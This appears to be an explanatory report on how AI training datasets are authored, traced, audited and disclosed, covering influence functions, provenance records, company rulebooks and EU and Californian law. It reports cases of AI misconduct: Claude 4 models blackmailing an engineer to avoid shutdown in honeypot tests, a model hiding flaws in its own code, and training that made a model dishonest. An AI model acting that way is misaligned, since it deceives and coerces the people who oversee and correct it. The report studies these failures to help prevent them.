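The ranking clearly contains information, but deleting the worst examples would not fix the model. The bad advice was so redundant that a random 5% of it produced at least as much misalignment as the full set. The scores also worked best on the model that produced them, so rankings from a small stand-in model may not be reliable for a larger one.

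Influence functions tend to find examples that share wording with the reply, even when an auditor is interested in a broader trait. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) replace the reply with a direction in the model's activations that represents the trait, like the persona vectors used to screen sets before training. They tested this method on four datasets by removing the top-ranked examples and retraining, and it worked better than ordinary influence functions. A simpler version without gradients was about 20 times as fast and often did about as well as ordinary influence functions. Speed hardly matters for a small set, since even the slow methods took less than 20 minutes for 1,000 examples.

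Goodfire used a similar technique to find out why OLMo 2 had started complying with harmful requests during preference training. The researchers averaged the difference in activations between complying and refusing, then looked for training pairs with a similar difference between the preferred and rejected replies. In the highest-ranked pairs, the harmful reply was often labelled as the preferred one, which looked like a labelling mistake. Removing the top 30,000 of 378,000 pairs and retraining reduced harmful replies by 63%, while reversing the labels on those pairs instead reduced them by 78%.

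The largest reduction, 84%, came from removing everything written by four of the 20 models that had generated the preference pairs. The method would work for human writers too. A team that has recorded who wrote each demonstration can leave out one author at a time with only a few retrainings, and might learn more than it would from ranking individual examples.

In a set of 80 examples, an auditor can retrain the model without each group in turn. Influence scores are more useful for a set of several thousand, where they can suggest which groups to remove first. They shouldn't be the only evidence against an example.

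### The training Anthropic removed from Claude Opus 4.8

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) explains that the previous model, Opus 4.7, was trained in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents, which are other AI systems that try to cheat or manipulate it. Anthropic found that this training had "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty" and left it out of Opus 4.8.

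The explanation appears in a short section about Vending-Bench 2, a test by the company Andon Labs in which a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, starting with $500. It has to find suppliers, negotiate by email and set prices. Andon Labs found no clear cases in Opus 4.8 of the worrying behaviour it had seen in other recent models. But Opus 4.8 fell for more scams, negotiated worse deals and ended up with less money:

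| Effort setting | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High | $7,971 | $5,787 |
| Max | $10,937 | $2,992 |

The vending results fit Anthropic's account, but the evidence for the link is thin. Anthropic says it monitors how different training environments affect alignment, but doesn't explain how it traced the dishonesty to this component or how much the component contributed. The system card doesn't report retraining Opus 4.7 without the component while keeping everything else the same. Comparing the two released models can't replace that test, because Opus 4.8 is an upgrade with better results in nearly every area, so its training presumably differed in other ways too.

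For the same reason, it is unclear how much of Opus 4.8's improvement in honesty came from the removal. Anthropic reports marked gains in honesty when the model works as an agent. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Opus 4.8 is its most honest AI model yet* cites the company's estimate that Opus 4.8 is about four times less likely than Opus 4.7 to let flaws in its own code go unmentioned.

Anthropic doesn't disclose whether people wrote the removed material, a model generated it, or it consisted of reinforcement learning tasks. The phrase "training environments" suggests reinforcement learning, whereas Ye and colleagues call it a "business skill dataset". The difference matters for tracing because a model that learns from its own actions helps create its later training data, so removing one early item can change everything that follows (*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, 2026). A fixed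 set of demonstrations doesn't have this problem. The case is therefore only an analogy for hand-written sets.

The removal may also have weakened the model's resistance to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file that an agent will read. Opus 4.8 is somewhat worse than Opus 4.7 at resisting these attacks. Anthropic doesn't connect this with the removed training, and says its other safeguards close the gap in practice. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, strongly suspects a connection, since a model with less practice against hostile agents should be easier to fool. That is plausible, but he also notes that the results for browsing the web followed a different pattern from those for using a computer, which a single cause wouldn't obviously explain.

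Anthropic had traced a problem to particular data before. *Where do LLM values come from* mentions a 2025 case in which certain datasets led Claude to hallucinate details from fictional stories about misaligned AI. With Opus 4.8, the company removed the whole component, which eliminated the dishonesty but also the useful skills. It says it is working on new training to improve the model's business abilities while keeping its behaviour ethical.

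## How can provenance survive when a model expands or rewrites the examples?

In many projects, as in Self-Instruct, people write only instructions, seed examples and perhaps some principles, and a model writes the rest. They still make the important choices, but readers can't see those choices from the finished set alone. Readers also need the set's provenance, which is a record of where each example came from and every change made to it since.

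Pęzik and colleagues used this approach for part of the training data for the Polish PLLuM models. Annotators compiled topics and wrote short subject prompts by hand. The model Mixtral 8x22B then followed a longer instruction to turn each prompt into a question, and another to write the answer. The team used the same model to validate the results.

The PLLuM training set has 38,106 "organic" examples from people, 33,789 examples converted from existing databases, and 5,679 synthetic examples. These labels simplify how the examples were made. According to the paper, the organic examples include conversations in which an early PLLuM model wrote the replies and people corrected them. A reader who saw only the label might assume that a person had written every word.

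### Anthropic's difficult advice

Anthropic has published an unusually full account of a model-written example set in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). The researchers set out to fix a fault in Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional test scenarios to avoid being shut down. They measured this with three "honeypots", staged situations that tempt a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time on average.

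Claude first generated tens of thousands of similar scenarios. Sonnet 4 was trained on about 10,000 conversations in which, according to a judge model, the assistant had resisted temptation. Misconduct fell only to 15%.

Next, they generated replies with an extra instruction in the system prompt, the text a developer places before a conversation. In the best version, they told the model to admit uncertainty, oppose deception, and object openly to unjust rules while leaving final decisions to humans. They deleted this instruction before training. The replies contained more reasoning about ethics and values, and misconduct fell to about 3%. Cutting some of the sets to exactly 8,000 conversations gave similar results, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference.

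Because these conversations closely resembled the test, training on them might have fixed little else. The researchers therefore built a set they call "difficult advice", in which the user faces the ethical dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. It took six steps:

1. Divide Claude's constitution into sections.
2. Generate scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem, such as arbitrating a copyright dispute about AI-generated content.
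3. Have Claude draft the prompt.
4. Have Claude review and rewrite the prompt, with guidance on how to improve it.
5. Generate a reply, using a temporary instruction that encourages answers in line with the constitution.
6. Have Claude reread the conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrite the reply to match it as closely as possible.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misconduct |
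| --- | --- | --- |
| No additional training | 0 | 22% |
| Honeypots, plain good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypots, with reasoning about values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| Honeypots, with reasoning about values | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice without step 4 | not stated | 2% |
| Difficult advice without step 6 | not stated | 19% |

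The advice set matched the larger honeypot set with one twenty-eighth of the text. The model trained on it also did best on a broader automated test of misaligned behaviour. The post's introduction gives the model's misconduct rate as zero, but the researchers say step 6 cut the rate 19-fold from 19%, which implies about 1%.

Without the final rewrite in step 6, the advice set had hardly any effect, even though the model that wrote the replies was already following an instruction about the constitution. A similar instruction had been enough without a rewrite in the honeypot conversations, so step 6 may matter only for the advice set. The researchers report results only for dropping steps 4 and 6, so the contribution of the temporary instruction in step 5 is unknown.

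### Who wrote the reply?

In step 6, a model following an instruction did work that a human author would normally do. The post prints the full rewriting prompt for a different dataset but only summarises the one for the advice set. The phrase "as closely as possible" also leaves much to the model's judgement. Kutasov and colleagues chose Claude Sonnet 4 for the work because the more capable Claude Opus 4 was more prone to the misconduct they were trying to remove. Another model might have rewritten the same drafts differently. An auditor could check this by giving the drafts and the instruction to a second model and comparing the two models' decisions.

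The appendix contains one advice conversation, chosen at random. A security architect for an electricity grid explains that automated defences need human approval if they might affect more than 10% of the network, and asks what the limit should be. The assistant declines to recommend a number, saying that the decision belongs to people who know the grid, and suggests different levels of approval for different risks. This is a reasonable answer, but another author might have given a number with caveats. An auditor would need the first draft to tell whether it already declined to give a number or the rewrite introduced that choice.

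Temporary instructions are even harder to detect, because the training file contains only the replies they influenced. Outsiders know the contents of the honeypot instructions only because Anthropic chose to publish them.

The researchers also tried the reverse. During training, they added an instruction that begins "You stop at nothing to achieve your goals" before well-behaved replies, and this reduced misconduct further. Someone who found that instruction in the training file might think Anthropic was trying to make the model ruthless. A record therefore has to show which instructions the model had when it wrote a reply and which ones accompanied the reply in training.

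Another human author appears only in the appendix, in first-person guidance to Claude on improving prompts. This writer complains that the simulated users introduce themselves by name, open with "Hi there", and write long, well-organised messages with too much context. The guidance therefore reflects one person's idea of how real people write. The grid architect gives no name or greeting but still writes four tidy paragraphs full of background, so auditors still need to check whether the model followed the guidance.

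In one respect, a model-written set is easier to audit than a hand-written one. People may never write down why they answered as they did, but a model needs written instructions, and an auditor can read a few pages of instructions more easily than thousands of replies.

An auditor who asks only for demonstrations would still miss part of what shaped the model. Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on machine-written documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs. These contain no prompts with replies to imitate, yet training on a large set of them cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In experiments with a smaller model, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

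### What a lineage record must keep

A lineage record lets someone trace a finished example back through each step to the people and models that shaped it. It must include the seed, the principle, the full text of every instruction, the version of every model, the filters, the rewrites, any human edits and the approvals.

Developers often leave out the model version. Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024) examined nearly 4,000 public datasets in *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*. Among those with machine-written text, the most common generator was "ChatGPT, version unspecified", at 15%. OpenAI has used that name for many different models, so it doesn't identify which one wrote the examples.

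The record should include filters because they determine which replies the trained model never sees. Kutasov and colleagues got worse results when they selected honeypot conversations with the preference model from their usual training than when they used a judge with specific instructions. They believe the preference model was poor at identifying good behaviour in such situations. A team should also keep the rejected replies so that an auditor can see what the filter removed.

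The record should also include the text produced at each step. Running the same instruction again usually gives different wording, and the company may have retired the model by then.

This invented record describes an example that a model developed from the landlord demonstration. The new prompt is, "A client owes me £640 for a website. Tell her I'll let her boss know she freelances on the side unless she pays today."

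| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Example | No. 2417, version 3 of the set |
| Seed | Landlord demonstration by Writer A |
| Principle | Help people press a legitimate claim, but do not write threats that could get them into legal trouble. |
| Prompt | Model M, version of 2 March, wrote it from instruction G5: "Invent a request from someone who is owed money and wants to threaten the debtor." |
| First reply | Model M, same version. It asks for payment, mentions small claims court, and explains why it leaves out the boss. Full text on file. |
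| Temporary instruction | "Be fair to both sides of a dispute." Present when the model wrote the reply, deleted before training. |
| Filter | Model N, version of 20 January, instruction J2: "Does this reply contain an improper threat?" Passed. Model N rejected 212 of the 3,000 replies in this batch, all on file. |
| Rewrite | Model M, instruction R1: "Make the reply fit the principle as closely as possible." It deleted the sentence about small claims court. |
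| Human edit | 9 March: Writer B restored the sentence, citing the ruling of 4 March that going to court is a lawful step. |
| Approval | 10 March: the policy lead approved this exact text. |

The finished reply looks fine, so no one could spot the mistake in the rewrite by reading it. The record shows that Model M treated a lawful step as a threat. Model M probably made the same mistake in other replies, and Writer B's edit corrected only this one. The team can now find every reply rewritten under R1 and check whether the rewrite removed a mention of court.

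Keeping such records is less work than it looks from the table. Thousands of examples share the same instructions and model versions, so the team can store each instruction once and refer to it by number. Software can save the drafts automatically. People only have to write the principles, the reasons for their edits and the approvals. The seed's rationale note still explains the original choice, although a reply based on the seed may no longer follow that reasoning.

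### What the tools can and cannot prove

Version control software, such as Git, keeps each saved version of a file, with the time and the account that saved it. It would show that the sentence about court disappeared and later came back, but not why, or whether the account's owner wrote the new text or pasted it from a chatbot. Specialised tools have gaps too. According to *SetGo* (2026), DataLad manages versions of data and code but doesn't check whether the licence information is complete, while MLflow records a model's settings and output files but not where its dataset came from.

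A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file's contents. Changing a single comma produces a different code. A company with a confidential example set can publish the set's hash before training and show the set to an auditor later. If the auditor computes the same hash, the file hasn't changed since the hash was published. The match doesn't prove that the company trained the model on that file.

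Hashes also fail when a model rewords the text. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them*, traced 1.45 million reinforcement learning examples, many of them maths problems, back to their origins. They used hashes to find exact copies, and for altered prompts they searched for text with a similar meaning and checked the matches by hand. They attributed more than 99.7% of the examples to 20 original sources. But a rewritten maths problem often keeps its numbers and structure, while the message to the freelancer's client shares so little wording with the landlord prompt that a similarity search might not connect them.

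A digital signature uses a secret key to record a person's approval of one exact version of a file, and any later change to the file makes the signature invalid. A valid signature is good evidence that someone with the policy lead's key approved the text, but not that the policy lead read it. Anyone who signs an approval covering thousands of replies should therefore state how many they read and how they chose which ones to read.

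Croissant is the MLCommons consortium's standard machine-readable format for describing datasets. The *Croissant Format Specification* (MLCommons, 2026) explains how to record where a dataset, file, column or single value came from, what process produced it, and which person or program was responsible. These details make up much of a lineage record. MLCommons (2026) reports that 700,000 datasets now have Croissant descriptions.

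The format recommends provenance entries but doesn't require them or guarantee that they are true. Even the specification's opening example has a questionable entry. It labels two 32-digit codes as SHA-256 hashes, which are usually written with 64 digits. The codes may be shortened for the example or come from an older kind of hash. Automatically generated descriptions also omit details. *Croissant Baker* (2026) tested seven datasets by uploading them to Hugging Face and Kaggle. Hugging Face inserted a placeholder where the file hashes should be, and Kaggle computed one hash for the entire archive. Neither site filled in the licence or version automatically.

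### What audits of public datasets found

Outsiders can check some of this information themselves. Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, reviewed 1,858 datasets used for fine-tuning. They traced the licences by hand through papers, code repositories and websites, then compared their findings with what three popular sites displayed:

| Site | No licence listed | Listing too permissive | Listing agreed with the review |
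| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GitHub | 72% | 29% | 43% |
| Hugging Face | 69% | 27% | 35% |
| Papers with Code | 70% | 16% | 54% |

The researchers found no licence for 31% of the datasets, so most of the datasets that sites listed without a licence did have one. The "too permissive" column includes datasets with no listed licence whose creators had restricted their use. Some listings were wrong. Of the 462 datasets that Hugging Face showed as open to commercial use, the review classed 122 as limited to non-commercial or academic use. People had often confused a project's code licence with its data licence.

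Restrictions also get lost when one dataset is built from another. Longpre and colleagues found that 21% of the text they examined, by volume, had a non-commercial licence, but 99.8% came from at least one source with restrictions on commercial use. Often the source was a model whose owner forbids using its output to build competing products. Both audits counted such terms as restrictions, although lawyers dispute whether the terms bind people who didn't generate the text. A team that expands its seeds with another company's model should record the terms in force when it generates the examples.

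The Data Provenance Initiative's software produces a Data Provenance Card, a kind of bibliography that lists the sources, creators and licences of all the datasets in a collection. This is useful for a model trained on hundreds of datasets, but it wouldn't record edits to individual examples, such as who deleted a sentence from a reply.

Li, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Roots*, used language models to work out which datasets were built from which others, based on papers, web pages and dataset descriptions. Starting with 83 popular post-training datasets, they found 430 connected by 971 links, most of them poorly documented. One dataset, open-instruct-v1, had incorporated Self-Instruct more than once, and 46% of its examples were redundant. Another had inherited 38% of the questions in a maths test from its sources, though its creators had never added the test themselves. The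 method depends on what creators wrote down, so the researchers acknowledge that it can't recover sources that someone forgot to mention or concealed. It also couldn't find a temporary instruction that a company deleted and never published.

### Reviewing a sample

A team with 10,000 model-written replies will probably read only some of them. If a share p of the replies is defective, the chance that n randomly chosen replies contain no defects is approximately

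(1 − p)ⁿ

If reviewers find no defects in 300 random replies, they can be 95% confident that the defect rate is below about 1%, because a sample that size has only about a 5% chance of missing a 1% problem. A set of 10,000 could still contain nearly 100 bad replies. The 1% limit assumes that reviewers recognise every defect they see. If they notice only half, it rises to about 2%.

A 1% defect rate may be harmless if the defects are scattered typos, but not if they all teach the model the same thing. Fewer than 100 good e-mails were enough to change how the PLLuM models wrote e-mail. If the training set of 77,574 examples contained 100 bad e-mails, a random sample of 300 examples would have a 68% chance of including none of them.

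Model-written sets are particularly likely to have clustered defects, because one bad seed or instruction affects every reply derived from it. A lineage record lets reviewers sample from each cluster. Suppose 200 seeds have produced 50 replies each, and all 50 from one seed are bad. A random sample of 400 replies has a 13% chance of missing them all. Reading two replies from every seed also means reading 400, but it always includes two of the bad ones. If only half of that seed's replies are bad, the chance of missing them is 36% with the random sample and 24% with two from every seed. The same method works for rewriting instructions, filters and model versions.

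Reviewers should sample the final text, after the last filter and rewrite. Someone who sampled Anthropic's advice set after step 5 would have read replies that barely changed the model's behaviour.

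## What do AI companies disclose, and what does the law require?

A company's own reviewers can sample its demonstrations, but outsiders usually have to rely on what it publishes. That may include a behaviour specification, a few paragraphs in a system card, and the training data summaries that European and Californian law now require. These documents contain very little about the demonstrations, though they cover the rules for the assistant's behaviour well.

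### OpenAI's rulebook and its worked examples

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives every instruction a level of authority. Nobody can override a root-level rule. An explicit request overrides a user-level rule, and an implicit one can override a guideline. For example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate implies some swearing. Separate commentary explains some of the reasoning. OpenAI has placed the document in the public domain. With an earlier announcement, it also released the source text and a set of prompts for testing whether models follow it.

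The Spec includes short sample conversations, usually with one reply that follows the rules and one that breaks them. In one, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The good reply starts planning, while the bad one first asks the user to consider the ethics. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that examples should use hard prompts near a decision boundary, take a clear position, and show a tone that is difficult to describe in prose. Such examples show the rule, the chosen reply and a rejected alternative, which is more than most demonstration files contain.

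In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: being faithful to human intent, minimising harm, being honest and transparent, facilitating human agency, and acting with care. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), compares the old and new versions. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach a model or a reader what to do in difficult cases. For example, if a tenant wanted help threatening to burn down the landlord's house, every relevant rule would favour refusing. That example wouldn't help an author decide whether to leave out the tax office and write the rest of the message.

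An easy example can still correct a bad habit, such as lecturing the user. Few people would hesitate over the tobacco plan, but an assistant might well lecture the user about it anyway. Mowshowitz's point matters more for outsiders who want to know where the boundary lies. If the published examples avoid the hard choices, whoever writes the demonstrations has to make those choices, and they stay private.

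OpenAI publishes dated versions and a changelog, which makes its revision history useful. Its *Model Release Notes* describe an August 2026 update that clarified how to handle false premises, the subject of the Hillary Clinton sample in the InstructGPT guide. According to an entry in the later changelog, OpenAI changed "Control and communicate side effects" from a root-level rule to a user-level principle, but the entry doesn't explain why. Mowshowitz regrets the change, although when he consulted an AI model, its answer was that the change would make no practical difference.

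Such a change could make an old demonstration wrong. For example, a demonstration might show the assistant insisting on confirmation before deleting files, even though the user had told it not to ask. That behavior might be right under a root-level rule but wrong under a user-level one. Readers can't tell from the changelog whether OpenAI had any such examples or replaced them.

Outsiders also can't match a model to the edition of OpenAI's Model Spec it was trained on. OpenAI usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models, and acknowledges that training may lag behind. It gives three other reasons a model might depart from the rules: training can accidentally teach something inconsistent with them, training can't cover every situation, and a model can learn the right answers for the wrong reasons. Someone who sees ChatGPT break a rule can't tell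 whether a demonstration contradicted the rule or the model drew the wrong lesson from a demonstration that followed it.

OpenAI tests how well its models follow its Model Spec. Its Model Spec Evals use a small number of scenarios meant to cover as many of the document's statements as possible, and OpenAI publishes the results by section for successive models. It reports broad improvement over time, but notes that a small part of this comes from judging older models by newer rules. Because there are so few scenarios, the results are a better measure of adherence to the Spec as a whole than to any one rule.

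### Anthropic's named authors

Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI relies on rules of action, whereas Anthropic emphasises character and virtue. Anthropic's constitution for Claude explains most of its principles at length, but it discusses difficult situations in prose and has few sample replies. Someone writing demonstrations would learn more from it about Anthropic's reasons than about the form an answer should take.

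Anthropic's constitution also names its authors. Amanda Askell wrote most of it and Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts. Chris Olah, Jared Kaplan, Holden Karnofsky and several Claude models are also listed. OpenAI says that dozens of people have contributed text to the Model Spec and that staff from many departments approve the final changes, but its account of the process doesn't name them. Outsiders therefore know whom to ask about a principle in Anthropic's constitution, but they still don't know who wrote the demonstrations, because the people who wrote the constitution may not have written any.

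| Item | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rules | Model Spec, which doesn't include every internal policy distinction | Constitution; Claude also receives more specific guidelines |
| Reasons | Commentary beside some rules | Long explanations of most principles |
| Named authors | Dozens of unnamed contributors | Five people, several Claude models and other contributors |
| Examples | Short conversations, usually with a good and a bad reply | Situations discussed in prose, with few sample replies |
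| Training data | General descriptions | General descriptions, and detailed research posts on some sets |
| Revision history | Dated versions and a changelog | A 2023 list of principles and a much longer text in 2026 |
| Measured adherence | Published results by section, with public test prompts | Alignment tests in system cards |

The other large developers disclose less. Google has published short policy guidelines for its Gemini app, mostly about material the assistant should avoid. In 2025 xAI began publishing the system prompts for its assistant Grok, but these don't show what Grok learned in training. Meta seems to have no public rulebook comparable to OpenAI's or Anthropic's, and the best information about its rules came from a leak.

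None of these documents would let someone check a demonstration set against the rules. OpenAI describes the Spec as an interface rather than an implementation, and deliberately leaves out the training recipe for particular behaviours because it may change. That is reasonable for a rulebook, but the omitted recipe includes the demonstrations. Another company could publish an identical rulebook and train on quite different replies. It is also unclear whether OpenAI trains on the Spec's own examples.

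### Two passages in a system card

AI companies release reports called system cards with new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 has two short passages about where training data comes from and who works on it. The first lists material from the web, data from labelling services and paid contractors, data from users who have opted in, and data generated inside Anthropic. This passage follows the company's usual wording, which Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes.

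In the second passage, which is standard text, Anthropic says that crowd workers help with preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, and that it works only with platforms that share its commitment to fair pay. None of those tasks is writing replies for a model to imitate. The contractors in the first passage may write such replies, or they may only label or rank replies. The text doesn't give the number of people, the instructions they followed or the share of examples they wrote. Both passages fit on one page of the later card for Claude Opus 5.

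A system card can still reveal something important about training data. For example, Anthropic disclosed in the Opus 4.8 card that it had dropped a training component linked to dishonesty. *Teaching Claude Why* gives more information about authorship than either passage. But Anthropic made both disclosures voluntarily and chose which cases to cover.

### The sample replies Meta did not mean to publish

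In August 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots, with sample prompts and acceptable and unacceptable replies, so it served partly as a writing guide. Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it.

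Some of the samples allowed a chatbot to have romantic conversations with a child and to compliment a child's appearance, though not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Others allowed it to argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people, or to make up a story about a public figure's health as long as it said the story was untrue. Meta confirmed the document was genuine. It said the samples about children were mistakes that contradicted its policies, and it removed them after Reuters asked about them. A US senator announced an investigation within a day.

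Meta's response shows why sample replies deserve as much scrutiny as rules. The company said its policies already prohibited content that sexualises children. A reader who saw only that rule would have had no reason to worry, because almost everyone agrees with it. The samples showed which replies counted as acceptable in practice, and several departments had approved them.

The document doesn't prove that Meta trained a model on these replies. It said the acceptable replies weren't necessarily ideal or even preferable, so some may have marked only the limit of what reviewers should tolerate. Reuters established which departments approved the standards, but not who wrote each sample or whether anyone objected. A dissent field would have helped both the public and whoever at Meta had to find out how the samples were approved.

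A smaller leak involved one of Anthropic's suppliers. According to Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites*, a spreadsheet reportedly made by the data-labelling company Surge AI listed websites that gig workers should use or avoid while helping to improve Claude's replies. It was in an open Google Drive folder until Business Insider pointed this out. The list is much less troubling than Meta's samples, but it is also part of a writing guide, and it shows that a supplier may hold records an auditor needs.

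### Projects that released their examples

Some developers have published their demonstrations in full. In 2023, Databricks released Dolly's training set of prompts and replies written by its employees. The same year, volunteers wrote and ranked conversations for OpenAssistant, and Hugging Face released No Robots, a set modelled on InstructGPT's demonstrations. In 2024, the research institute Ai2 released the much larger training mixture for its Tülu 3 models.

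| Set | Size | Who wrote it | What each record contains besides the text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dolly | About 15,000 prompts and replies | More than 5,000 Databricks employees | Type of task |
| OpenAssistant | 161,443 messages | More than 13,500 volunteers | Author's code, date, ratings, and whether a model wrote the message |
| No Robots | 10,000 prompts and replies | Skilled annotators | Type of task |
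| Tülu 3 | 939,344 prompts with replies | Ai2 staff, language models, and the authors of earlier sets | Name of the source dataset |

OpenAssistant discloses the most about who wrote its examples. Each volunteer has a code instead of a name, so researchers can study one person's work separately. Several volunteers often answered the same prompt, and others ranked the answers. The file includes the lower-ranked replies, which most demonstration sets don't keep, but it doesn't explain why people preferred one reply to another. Of the 226 contributors who answered a survey, 89% were men, and the median age was 26. They are a small part of the whole group, but the results suggest that the set may over-represent the judgement of young men.

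Dolly's documentation describes the employees who wrote the examples as a group, not individually. Databricks warns that the subjects may reflect the makeup of its workforce. It explains that it kept the writing guidelines short so that more people would finish the task, which may have made the examples less consistent. It also told employees not to use generative AI. The examples have no author codes, so nobody outside the company can check whether a few prolific people shaped the set.

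The Tülu 3 mixture includes 24 hand-written prompts about the model and its makers, each repeated ten times. These 240 items make up less than 0.03% of the mixture. Anyone can find and read them, which isn't possible with the identity examples in most commercial assistants. But combining datasets loses information. For the 7,132 conversations Tülu 3 takes from OpenAssistant, its files keep the text and the name of the source but omit the volunteers' codes and the competing replies.

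Ai2 has continued to release its data, including the Dolci sets for Olmo 3 in 2025. This openness made some tracing experiments possible. Goodfire could find OLMo 2 preference pairs that seemed to reward harmful replies because Ai2 had published them, and no outsider could do the same for GPT-6 or Claude. But none of these four projects published a rationale note for each reply.

### What the EU requires

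The European Union's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content since 2 August 2025. Providers of older models have until August 2027. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) states that the summary must cover every stage of training, including alignment and fine-tuning, so the requirement applies to hand-written demonstrations too.

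The template gives hand-written examples little space. Section 2.6 covers sources that fit nowhere else, such as offline material, datasets labelled by people the provider hired, and human-generated data used in reinforcement learning. The provider ticks a box and adds a narrative description. The section does not require names, numbers of writers, pay, instructions or sample replies.

Small sets can also go unnoticed in other parts of the template. Providers give the total size of their training text in one of three ranges, the largest being more than 10 trillion tokens. LIMA's 750,000 tokens would be less than a ten-millionth of that. Providers must name a public dataset only if it exceeds 3% of all the public data of its type used in training, so a company that trained on Dolly could cover it in a general description without naming it. For synthetic data, providers report which models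 generated it but not the instructions, seeds or principles behind it. A company could fill in the form for Anthropic's advice set without mentioning the rewrite that made it work.

Section 2.6 of OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) has two sentences, which say that OpenAI and its vendors create data to improve the model on many tasks, and that experienced professionals helped create examples of real-world knowledge work. The section on synthetic data is a little more specific. It names GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 among the generators and mentions other internal and third-party models, which may produce examples for purposes including safety and following instructions. A reader can't tell from the summary whether people or models wrote the examples that taught GPT-6 Astra when to refuse.

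The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin grades these summaries with a method set out by Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists 80 summaries, 64 of which it has graded, and another 46 models that it thinks need one but for which it found none. These are some of the grades:

| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
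| --- | --- | --- |
| Pleias 1.0 | A | A+ |
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | A | A+ |
| PLLuM-12B-base (Poland) | B+ | C+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | C | C |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | C | D+ |

The best grades went to smaller developers, several of which advertise their openness. The grades barely measure disclosure about demonstrations, because AIAL mainly assesses whether copyright holders and others can use the information to enforce their rights. AIAL's *Claude Opus 5* notes, for instance, that Anthropic names only one dataset, Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages. A company could get a good grade for listing websites without revealing anything about the people who wrote its refusals.

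The summaries can also be hard to find. AIAL complains in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that it found some almost by accident, and that Google uses one document for a whole family of models despite differences in their training. Sharing one document would make it hard to connect a change in a model's behaviour with a change in its data, even if the summaries were more detailed.

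The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the requirement since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. AIAL, citing the news site Euractiv, reports that the Office is investigating whether companies comply. The Office could ask for corrections, but two vague sentences about hired writers may be enough to satisfy section 2.6. The Commission says it designed the template to keep confidential exactly how providers curate data and train models.

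Regulators can see more than the public can. The Act's technical documentation rules require most providers to keep a file that the AI Office can request. The file must describe the training method, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and how the company obtained and selected its data. Open-source models are exempt unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The file could cover the purpose of a demonstration set and how the company recruited the people who wrote it, but the rules don't clearly require a reason for each reply.

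### What California requires

California's AB 2013, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires developers to post documentation about their training data before they offer a generative AI system, or a substantial modification of one, to Californians (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 3111*). It applies to systems released since January 2022. Popular AI (2026) explains in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* that fine-tuning can count as a substantial modification and that small companies are not exempt.

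The statute lists 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, what the data does for the system, the number and types of data points, when the developer collected and first used them, and whether it used synthetic data. A demonstration set is training data, so the statute should cover it. But a developer could probably identify the source as "our contractors" without naming anyone, and none of the topics covers the rules those contractors followed.

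In practice, companies have written even less. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in fewer than 300 words. It mentions authors only in a phrase about information that "human trainers and researchers" provide or generate. Because the text isn't divided by system, a new demonstration set could change how ChatGPT refuses requests while the summary stayed the same. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) found that Anthropic's first filing was also general.

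How far these laws reach into a record for a single demonstration is partly a matter of interpretation, but a plain reading suggests the following:

| Information | EU public summary | EU file for regulators | California summary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who wrote it | A general description, such as "our vendors" | How the company obtained the data, with no clear duty to name writers | The dataset's source or owner |
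| Which rule it serves | No | Only the aims of the model or its training | Only what the dataset does for the system |
| Why the author chose this reply | No | Reasons for main design choices, not single replies | No |
| Rejected replies and dissent | No | No | No |
| When it was written | Latest date of collection for all the data | No clear duty for single examples | Period of collection and date of first use |

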